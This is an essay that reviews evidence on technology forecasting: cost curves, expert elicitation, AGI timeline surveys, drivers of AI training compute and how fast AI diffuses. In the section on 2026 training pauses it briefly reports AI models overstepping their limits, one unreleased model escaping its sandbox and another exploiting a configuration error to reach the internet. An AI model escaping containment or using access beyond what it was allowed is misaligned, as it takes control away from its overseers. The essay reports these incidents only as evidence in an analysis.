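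Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A law based on economies of scale, in which cost depends only on how much manufacturers produce in a given year, was less accurate over short horizons. Another law combined Wright's and Moore's and fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Models of AI takeoff with dozens of adjustable settings could have the same problem. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

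Wright's and Moore's laws did about equally well because production of nearly everything in the database grew exponentially, which makes the laws almost equivalent. The data therefore can't show whether building more of a product lowers its cost. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) had the same problem with 51 products. It also tested Wright's law using the actual figures for future production. This is a fair test of the link between production and cost, but a real forecaster has to predict production too, and will make larger errors.

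All the laws became less accurate further into the future. Nagy and colleagues illustrated this with the cost of electricity from home solar panels, using data up to 2009. For 2020 they forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with an expected error of a factor of two (3 to 12 cents). For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five (0.4 to 11 cents).

### Why errors grow

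Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast errors should grow and then checked this against 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies. Each forecast used only six years of data and looked up to 20 years ahead. They assumed that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a steady trend plus a random shock, and that later years do not undo the shock. Leaving out a correction for small samples, the expected squared error is

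K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is now the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks that have not happened yet. The second comes from misjudging the trend, a mistake that grows the further the forecaster extends the line.

The two terms are equal when τ = m, meaning the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that, uncertainty about the true rate of progress matters more than future shocks. METR's time horizons go back to 2019, which gives about seven yearly changes. If they behaved like costs, which nobody has shown, uncertainty about the rate would contribute twice as much as future shocks to a forecast 14 years ahead. The Biological Anchors forecast failed in a similar way, because its wrong growth rate caused more error than its doubtful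 anchors.

Actual errors were larger than this formula predicts. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so shocks built up instead of cancelling out. Allowing for this roughly doubled the expected squared error, and the corrected formula matched the results at almost every horizon up to 20 years. Farmer and Lafond chose the size of the correction to fit the data, but it is still impressive that one number worked for so many horizons.

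They then forecast the price of solar panels, which cost 82 cents per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10 per cent cheaper each year. Their method gives a median of about 15 cents for 2030, and about a 5 per cent chance that panels will be no cheaper than in 2013. This forecast is much more useful than a trend line alone, because a planner can see how often similar extrapolations have been wrong.

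Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line gives typical shocks of about 0.1 for a technology that improves by 0.1 a year on the logarithmic scale, and about 0.4 for one that improves by 0.5. Training compute has grown faster than the cost of anything in their sample has fallen, so AI forecasters shouldn't assume that a steep trend is steady.

The sample is also skewed toward technologies that improved. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies but removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. This is reasonable for studying how improving technologies behave, but they judged improvement from each technology's whole record, which someone forecasting halfway through would not have had. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) write in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy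 transition* that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs after inflation. Farmer and Lafond's results therefore support extending a well-established trend, but they are much weaker evidence that a promising new technology will start one.

Of the 53 technologies that remained, 39 were chemicals (including metals such as aluminium) and only four were computer hardware or similar electronics. The 6,391 forecasts also overlap heavily, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of separate forecasts would. For forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

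*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test of Moore's law by Zhang and colleagues. They fitted the law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014, and all the actual figures for 2014 to 2018 fell within the predicted range. However, the test covered only four years, which is short compared with the 44 years of data used for the fit.

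### Experts against curves

Unlike these tests, Meng, Way and colleagues' *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021) compares trends with expert judgement. In an *expert elicitation*, researchers ask specialists for a central estimate and a range that the true value will probably fall within. Meng and colleagues checked such estimates for six energy technologies, along with forecasts from four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, against actual costs in 2019.

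The models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary of the study by the research centre CMCC, the models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods overestimated 2019 costs for five of the six. The researchers think government support and market changes sped up progress across the whole energy sector, changing the trend itself.

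They did not conclude that models beat experts in general. The longest forecast covered only ten years, and the six technologies share the same policies and markets, which makes them closer to one independent test than to six. The comparison is more convincing about overconfidence, because other research has found the same thing. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past expert forecasts often find them seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes outside the stated ranges.

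In a more extreme example, the lorry paper cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts that pointed to battery packs reaching around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, a price the market reached in 2024. Extrapolating a trend also requires judgement, as the paper's own forecast of $27 by 2050 shows. The price would fall from $100 to $27 after about four doublings of cumulative production, which would take only six years if production kept growing by 60 per cent a year. The forecast therefore seems to assume that growth will slow sharply, but the past trend does not show when.

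Expert forecasts can be too optimistic as well as too cautious. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Correcting for expert bias by moving every forecast in the same direction would therefore be a mistake.

Experts may do better if researchers ask them about a technology's characteristics instead of asking for a forecast. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026), Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation had to be customised, then used past data to convert the answers into likely rates of cost reduction. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. This is promising, although wide ranges make overlap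 easier to achieve. Similarly, AI researchers might be more reliable about what is delaying their experiments than about the year AGI will arrive.

### Why the solar projections failed

The large economic models that governments use for climate policy predicted solar costs less accurately than the curves did. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 per cent a year and were all below 6 per cent, but the actual fall was 15 per cent a year. Over the decade, the cost fell by about 80 per cent, compared with 23 per cent in the average projection and less than 46 per cent in the most optimistic one.

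Projections by the International Energy Agency, whose scenarios many governments rely on, were also much too high. In 2010, researchers used a simple version of Wright's law to make a forecast for 2020 that was far more accurate than any of these projections.

The modellers knew about Wright's law and included it in many of their models. They also added limits on how fast solar power could spread, and *floor costs*, below which prices could not fall. Without such limits, a model that minimises the cost of the energy system can produce a plan to build solar panels faster than anyone plausibly could. But the limits were largely guesses, and prices repeatedly fell below the floor costs. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for floor costs.

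Social pressure may have played a part too. Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz in 2021 that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80 per cent fall in cost in ten years, even though the cost of solar power had fallen that fast. The pressure apparently persists, as *Clean technology cost projections*, from October 2025, reports that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

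The modellers intended their projections to describe what would happen under certain assumptions, not to forecast, and scenario planners defend their work in the same way. This defence is less persuasive when none of 2,905 projections comes close to what happened, because a government that tested its plans against all of them would still have been unprepared. Scenarios protect people from surprise only if they cover a wide enough range, and trends can help writers judge how wide the range should be.

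Solar power is also the example that most favours trend forecasting. In the 1970s, nuclear power was growing about as fast as solar power has grown recently, but it then levelled off and its costs rose. Solar power may yet run into the material shortages and physical limits on efficiency that Gambhir (2021) lists among the reasons why costs might stop falling as they have in the past. The shape of the curve also depends partly on the forecaster's assumptions. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, finds that different reasonable assumptions about whether experience carries over between regions and competing designs lead to quite different forecasts, even with the same rate of learning.

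Even a good cost forecast leaves most of the social question open. Moore's law and Wright's law don't predict which towns will refuse planning permission for a solar farm, or what will happen to coal miners. Quartz reported that adoption of renewable energy had lagged behind the fall in its cost because of politics and opposition from established energy companies. Way and colleagues show that solar power still spread faster than most models expected. Both can be true, because solar power can spread faster than projected but more slowly than its price alone would suggest.

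### Lists of predictions

Scenarios are harder to score than cost curves. The closest thing to a test from the early scenario tradition is a list in Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* of a hundred innovations they thought were each very likely by the end of the century. The list included pocket telephones and business computers, as well as programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

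In 2002 Richard Albright published a scoring of the list by a panel of judges, who found that slightly under half of the innovations had arrived. The figure was about 80 per cent in computing and communications and below 50 per cent in every other field. Albright attributed this gap to the long, steady trends in underlying technology that computing and communications had depended on. The panel judged broad descriptions with hindsight, so the exact percentages depend on how generous its members were, but generosity would not easily explain such a large gap.

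*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, a 2017 study of *MIT Technology Review*'s predictions of breakthrough technologies, reaches a similar conclusion. It rates the magazine's record as poor and suggests that the editors focused too much on scientific advances. It argues that the decades-long improvement in electronic components would be a better guide to which technologies are about to become affordable.

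Kurzweil relied on those trends more than almost anyone, and his measured accuracy depends heavily on who scores his predictions. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of the predictions for 2009 that he had made in 1999, and counted 127 (86 per cent) as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged fewer than half to be right. They later judged more than half of his predictions for 2019 to be false.

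Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power were generally better than his forecasts of what people would do with it. For example, someone may correctly predict that computers will be able to recognise speech but wrongly conclude that most people will stop typing. Kokotajlo's essay has the same pattern. This supports the view that capability is easier to forecast than its social effects, though neither forecaster's record is large enough to measure the difference.

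Muehlhauser looked in 2019 for evidence on how well people forecast ten or more years ahead, and found very little. Many old forecasts were too vague to score or gave no probabilities. A forecaster also deserves little credit for getting an easy question right, such as whether Britain will still have a parliament in 2050. Researchers who score old forecasts often can't tell how hard the questions were, so they don't know whether a success rate of 50 per cent, for example, is good.

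### What AI forecasters got right and wrong

The best-known success of extrapolation in AI is a chess forecast. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020). They had thirty years of data and were forecasting only two years ahead, and chess has an official rating on which people and machines can be compared. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that most other attempts to forecast AI have not been very effective, perhaps because they aimed at vaguer targets such as "machine intelligence".

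Recent forecasts of AI performance on specific tests have mostly been too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and *superforecasters*, who have unusually good records on shorter-range questions. On average, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

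Tournament participants also estimated how quickly the training of image classifiers would become more efficient. The superforecasters' answers imply improvements of roughly 23 to 58 per cent a year, and the experts' answers imply 41 to 70 per cent. Epoch AI's estimate for language and vision together was between 2.2-fold and 5.6-fold a year. The measures cover different tasks, so the comparison is not exact, but the participants, like Cotra, underestimated the rate of improvement.

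The tournament also suggests that a good record on short-range questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on long-range ones. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters gave about a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong competition record, gave a 31 per cent chance of AGI by the same date. The questions were worded differently, but that is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference.

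Forecasts of AGI or something like it have moved a good deal:

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Target | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | published 2017 | High-level machine intelligence | 2061 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Advanced AI | 2060 |
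| Metaculus | October 2022 | "Weak" AGI | 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weak" AGI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | October 2022 | "Strong" AGI | 2040 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Strong" AGI | October 2032 |

The surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group. The median forecast changed by only one year between the first and second surveys. It then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Sarma and colleagues report that the median for full automation of labour moved even further over the same year, from 2164 to 2116. They also find that rewording a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, about as much as the 13-year shift.

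A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict which way her next revision will go. If she expects to bring her predicted date forward next year, she already has a reason to do it now. So if a group's forecasts keep moving earlier, its members have probably been reacting too slowly. Sarma and colleagues consider it significant that surveys, prediction platforms and compute models have all moved earlier. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but survey respondents and Metaculus forecasters see the same new models, and many have read the same compute forecasts.

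Metaculus forecasts have moved both earlier and later. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues put them at around five years from 2025, even for definitions that require robotics. By July 2026 the median for strong AGI was October 2032, about two years later than that estimate, and the median for weak AGI had returned to the year forecasters chose in 2022. Forecasters may move a date later because they think AI is progressing more slowly, or because they have reread the conditions and decided that some awkward part of the test will take longer. These forecasts can't be scored until an AI meets the conditions or it becomes clear that the date was far too early.

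The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, which should eventually provide a better record of their accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half the variation in the answers came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A typical expert's range therefore leaves out much of the group's overall uncertainty. This resembles the overconfidence that Meng and colleagues found in energy experts, though whose ranges are too narrow won't be clear until the outcomes are known.

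Early signs suggest the panel is also too cautious. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results implied its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In spring 2026, however, the panel's median date for AGI was still 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Some of the difference from Metaculus is due to the demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

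The panel's median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of these problems. If mathematicians accept it as a solution, it will have come 14 years before the deadline. That would count against experts who had put most of the probability in the 2030s, but it would not prove the 60 per cent wrong, because the forecast allowed for any date up to 2040.

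Over the past few years, AI has improved on specific tests faster than most experts expected but more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. Neither error is a reliable guide to the date of AGI, which requires much more than good test results. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell whose probabilities deserve trust. Kurzweil made predictions ten and twenty years ahead, but he and the volunteers disagreed widely about how many of the ten-year ones came true. Forecasters' records at that range are too thin to settle the choice between 2032 and 2050, so anyone choosing has to rely mostly on an argument about how AI progress works.

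## Whether human decisions can change the compute trend

Most forecasts that start from compute assume it will keep growing at roughly its past rate. This assumption matters, since correcting the growth rate in Cotra's forecast moved her date by about twenty years. People who think that choices shape technology reply that a compute curve only reflects what companies have decided to buy. If they are right, extending the curve means predicting what those companies will decide, and the companies could choose differently. Moore's law is a good source of evidence because it lasted for decades and historians have studied how.

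### Why Moore's law held

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, accepted that technologies often change in persistent patterns, but he disliked economists' habit of calling them "natural". The word can mean either what engineers do as a matter of course or what nature dictates. MacKenzie argued that a technology keeps improving only while people keep working on it, which they do partly because they expect it to keep improving. The path of a thrown stone, by contrast, is determined by physics alone.

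MacKenzie's main example was the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed that the fastest machines would become about ten times faster every five years. The designer of one supercomputer, the ETA10, told MacKenzie that he had therefore aimed for ten times the speed of its predecessor. An expert advised the designer that chips would be about four times faster, so he used several processors to get the remaining factor of 2.5. The shared expectation also discouraged designers from aiming much higher, because doing so would have meant a bigger technical risk and might have produced a machine that cost more than the $20 million or so that customers would pay.

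Chip makers coordinated more formally, through roadmaps published by the American industry association. The roadmaps took Moore's law as their baseline, and companies, investors and governments planned research around them. According to *Dominance of the Digital (1990–2016)*, semiconductor companies all aimed for exactly the same targets. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, argues that the law was so accurate partly because manufacturers spent vast sums on meeting it. Moore came to agree, and Sarma and colleagues quote him calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone knew that a firm that progressed more slowly than the law predicted would fall behind.

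This explanation doesn't work for the law's first ten years. Moore's original prediction had already come true by 1975, and Mollick (2006) quotes him as saying that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around his forecast then. MacKenzie's evidence was about supercomputers, and he complained that almost nobody had studied what caused Moore's law.

Mollick's history also makes the trend look less regular. When Moore lowered his forecast in 1975, he expected growth to slow by about 1980, because a new kind of memory chip would leave designers little room to improve layouts further. The new chip failed, and the slowdown came almost immediately. Moore's graph that year showed no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he left out products far below the limit of what factories could make. His business partner Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two popular articles without this explanation,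 so readers saw nearly twenty years of unbroken progress.

The density of memory chips then grew steadily from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, doubling about every 26 months. Mollick thinks foreign competition was critical in setting this pace. Manufacturers had settled on similar methods and sold almost interchangeable chips, so they competed mainly on price, and any that missed a generation would have struggled to compete.

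The Technium, a blog about technology, asks whether such curves are self-fulfilling or show something deeper. It describes a graph of vehicle speeds that pointed to spaceflight at about the time of Sputnik, and to a Moon landing decades before most enthusiasts expected one. The graph probably did not cause the Soviet space programme, but what happened next suggests that progress also depends on funding decisions. The United States stopped paying for crewed Moon landings after 1972, and nobody made another for at least fifty years. A trend can be a good guide to what is technically possible and still depend completely on someone's willingness to fund it. MacKenzie also acknowledged that many technological prophecies fail, because the material world limits which ones people can make come true.

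### What has made training compute grow

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2, so together they account for essentially all the growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth.

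If companies stopped increasing their training budgets, cheaper computing alone would raise training compute about sevenfold in five years, compared with more than 3,000-fold at the current rate. Even the sevenfold increase is uncertain, because chip designers fund the next generation of chips from sales of the current one.

Epoch AI has also divided the growth in another way, using 63 leading models released since 2018:

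| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in each training run | 1.69× | about two fifths |
| More computing power per chip | 1.41× | about a quarter |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | about a third |

Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. A company that starts a run today commits to today's chips and methods, while a rival that starts later can use better ones. In a simple model, the effective compute available to a new run grows as e^(gt). A run of length L that has to finish on a fixed date then gets total effective compute proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g. The best length therefore falls as progress speeds up, from about 11 months if the available compute triples each year to about 5 months if it grows tenfold.

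Epoch AI warns that training compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer, though developers might make up for it by using more chips. Multiplying the first two rows of the table gives growth of about 2.4-fold a year, which would be an 80-fold increase over five years. That annual rate is close to the growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, which has been 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. So growth in training compute could slow considerably without anyone deciding to slow it.

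A few companies make most of the spending decisions. Epoch AI (2026) identifies five developers at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of the computing capacity comes from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that, as of October, these four companies planned a combined $720–740 billion in capital spending for 2026.

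If those four companies increased their spending 3.5-fold every year, as developers have done with training, it would reach about $9 trillion in 2028. The cost of training can grow that fast only while it is a small part of the total. Developers could still take a larger share of AI compute, because Epoch AI thinks most of it probably doesn't go to frontier AI. But Epoch AI also notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that producing compute much faster would require dramatic changes to the economy.

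### Forecasts that attract money

The boards of these companies have to guess what AI will be worth in several years, so forecasts of AI can change how much they spend. Sarma and colleagues call a forecast's effect on what it predicts *reflexivity*. An optimistic forecast can speed up development by attracting money and talented staff, while a pessimistic one can slow it down by discouraging investors. An alarming forecast might also lead governments to regulate, and so help prevent what it describes.

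A forecast can be accurate and still depend on people believing it. Suppose compute would double 0.5 times a year if nobody expected growth, and investors fund another 0.7 of a doubling for each one they expect. If they expect g doublings a year, the actual number is 0.5 + 0.7g, so their expectations come true when g is about 1.67. Anyone who extrapolated that trend would be right every year, although 70 per cent of the growth came from people expecting it. If investors became more cautious and funded only 0.5 of a doubling for each one they expected, growth would eventually settle at one doubling a year, with no change in the technology.

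Sarma and colleagues think a shared timeline can help companies, governments and safety researchers coordinate their preparations, as chip makers did with their roadmaps. The danger is that forecasters and AI companies may all make the same mistake, because they belong to the same social circles and have similar incentives.

Reflexivity also weakens one of the RAND review's recommendations about evidence. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as a highly robust signal, partly because investors are making informed bets with their own money. Their ratings are supposed to reflect how independent each signal is, but if forecasts of AGI help persuade people to invest, the investment isn't independent evidence for those forecasts. A forecaster who shortens her timeline because spending has risen may be responding to investors who had read her last forecast. Sarma and colleagues warn that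 markets can be irrational, but that is a slightly different problem.

Believing that something is inevitable can also discourage people from opposing it. MacKenzie gives the example of improvements in nuclear missile accuracy. Some people thought these were dangerous because they might make a first strike attractive, but often felt unable to oppose them because they assumed arms control could not stop them. This lack of opposition helped make the improvements possible.

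### Whether competition removes the choice

Trend forecasters can accept that each company may be free to stop and still think the curve is reliable. They would argue that a company that stopped would lose ground to its rivals, and the rivals would carry on. Mollick's account of memory chips supports this argument, since competition made the pace steadier in that industry. MacKenzie found the same reasoning in ordinary factories, where an important argument for mechanisation was that other firms and countries would mechanise anyway.

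Anthropic is a good example because it takes the risks of AI unusually seriously. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing dangerous systems, and removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. If a company with Anthropic's views won't promise to stop alone, a less worried one seems unlikely to do so.

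A shortage of chips makes one company's restraint even less effective. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that companies could not get enough compute to meet demand, even with record spending. If a developer cancels an order during a shortage, the supplier can sell the chips to someone else, and the world's total compute stays the same. The cancellation might still delay the largest training run if that developer was planning it.

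Trend forecasters also point to how long the growth in computing has lasted. Kurzweil emphasised that computing power per dollar kept rising through two world wars and the Great Depression. This record is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of human choices than it seems, since governments paid for some of the first electronic computers because of the war. A chart that covers a century also hides interruptions that would matter a lot to people living through them. If computing power doubles every two years, a complete two-year halt removes only one of the century's fifty doublings. But a two-year halt starting in 2027 could greatly affect what governments have ready when AGI arrives.

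Competition may prevent a single company from changing the trend, but governments can restrict all the companies in a country at once. American export controls on advanced chips appear to have had a large effect on China. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei's own chips has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which would put the Huawei site about 27 months behind. Some of this gap would probably exist without the controls, because Chinese chip makers started from behind. Chinese companies can also still use advanced chips remotely. The controls' effect on who has compute is therefore clearer than their effect on the total amount.

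An agreement between rivals could in principle change the compute trend. The semiconductor roadmaps show that competitors can coordinate the pace of a technology, but they needed little enforcement because falling behind hurt a company anyway. Each company would gain by breaking an agreement to slow down, so the companies would need a way to check on each other, or a government would need to punish those that cheat.

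### The pauses and spending plans of 2026

Several companies paused some of their training in 2026, which is evidence against the view that competition makes such pauses impossible. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company ran it, and that OpenAI was moving resources to safety. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

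OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, after the company had tightened its security and blocked internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But by 17 November Epoch AI had tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was at the top of Epoch's capability index along with Anthropic's Fable 5.2.

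These pauses show that a company can stop without waiting for its rivals, at least briefly and when its own systems have misbehaved. They are weak evidence that anyone would stop long enough to change the trend, because a company whose agents keep escaping has commercial and legal reasons to fix the problem before continuing, even if it has no wish to slow AI down.

Proposals for a more general slowdown have produced little that would directly reduce compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take without its competitors. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't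 necessary. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Auditors might find reasons to delay a particular model, but audits don't require companies to buy fewer chips.

The companies' spending plans barely changed. Fitzgerald's figures for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft cover the period before and after most of these events:

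| Date of guidance | Planned capital spending for 2026 |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | more than $640 billion |
| July 2026 | $720–745 billion |
| October 2026 | $720–740 billion |

The small fall in October came from Microsoft, which cut its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. In the third quarter the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Suppliers seem to have had more influence on the total than people who wanted a slowdown. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google had more demand for its data centres than it could meet. A shortage of chips, buildings or electricity can delay the opening of a data centre.

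Investors may be a stronger restraint. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value the day after announcing their results, according to Business Standard. Google, Meta and Amazon had all spent more cash than they brought in. Alphabet, Google's parent, was planning to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta was considering $95 billion. Managers had a lot of freedom while their companies could pay for data centres out of profits, but now they increasingly have to persuade outsiders to pay.

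So far, lenders and shareholders have mostly agreed to fund the growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), using Anthropic as its example, argued in August, before share prices fell, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. But LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they generate. If lenders and shareholders refused to cover such a shortfall, human decisions would have slowed the trend, though out of concern for returns rather than safety.

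It is too early to see any effect of the 2026 pauses in Epoch AI's data, and the effect might always be too small to see. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a complete halt of 11 days leaves it about 5 per cent lower than it would have been. Adding the two weeks in August raises the shortfall to about 10 per cent. Epoch AI estimates annual growth at fourfold to sixfold, so a 10 per cent difference would be too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in that estimate. Both calculations overstate the effect because OpenAI's rivals kept training.

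Growth in training compute could already have slowed without the slowdown appearing in public data. Epoch lists Grok 4, a model from mid-2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the trend had continued, the largest run in late 2026 would be about eight times bigger. Companies may have trained models of that size without publishing the details, or they may not have trained them at all, and we can't tell which from the public record.

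Epoch's capability index doesn't show a slowdown either. In November its frontier was still rising by about 14 points a year, the average since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Twenty-five days of progress at that rate is about one point, so a two-year average would hardly change even if progress had stopped completely in October.

Growth in the supply of chips slowed in 2024, well before the pauses. Growth in the size of the largest data centres may slow next. Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If the capacity of the largest data centre kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6 million by January 2028, but Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by then. Another company may have a bigger site that Epoch doesn't know about. A data centre on this scale takes about two years to build, so if the arguments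 of 2026 changed what companies chose to build, the difference would mostly appear in 2028.

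## How quickly new capabilities change work and the economy

Sarma and colleagues stress that a capability can exist well before organisations deploy it and society changes. Even if the data centres of 2028 open on time and developers use them to train models as capable as trend forecasters expect, most offices and hospitals could still work much as they do now. Trend forecasters mostly expect a short delay, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to last decades. Surveys of how people have used capable AI over the past several years provide some evidence about this delay.

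### The case for fast diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that hospitals and courts rarely used modern AI to make predictions about individuals. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that those tools spread slowly because each was a specialised product. Before its doctors could use a sepsis predictor, a hospital had to hold long meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire people to connect the tool to existing systems, and send staff for training. But a doctor can start using a chatbot by typing in a question. Because AI is general and in some ways resembles a person, a lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal, without a new building or computer system.

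The essay argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most conservative adopters, although the most aggressive ones determine the pace. It cites one study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Much of this use bypassed institutions.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that such figures include a lot of mundane work. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The gap between 12 and 76 per cent is so large that the two surveys must have used different questions or sampled very different doctors.

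The two sides are closer on doctors than one would expect from these numbers. Scott Alexander, a doctor who contributed to the AI Futures essay, describes typing in a treatment plan and asking the AI whether it sees any red flags. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this sensible, because even an unreliable AI is good at catching errors. But they expect malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation to stop doctors from handing over treatment decisions. Even in a cautious profession, people can start using AI informally without permission, but the profession may not get much more done as a result, since a doctor who asks for a second opinion may still see the same number of patients.

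Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that access to a capability is not enough to get people to use it comes from ChatGPT. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. GPT-5 then started choosing the model automatically, and use of reasoning models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as an example of the hard work they said companies would have to do to build usable products. However, OpenAI removed this barrier with a single update, and users did not have to learn anything.

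AI Futures Project also expects capable AI to remove barriers to its own use. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited the two decades developers spent on driverless cars as evidence of a limit on how quickly AI can be put to use. AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the delay reflects how inefficiently AI learns from data, and that this efficiency could improve. It adds that AI companies with superintelligence could use it to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. It accepts that industrial uses face more barriers, especially if they require robots or rebuilt factories.

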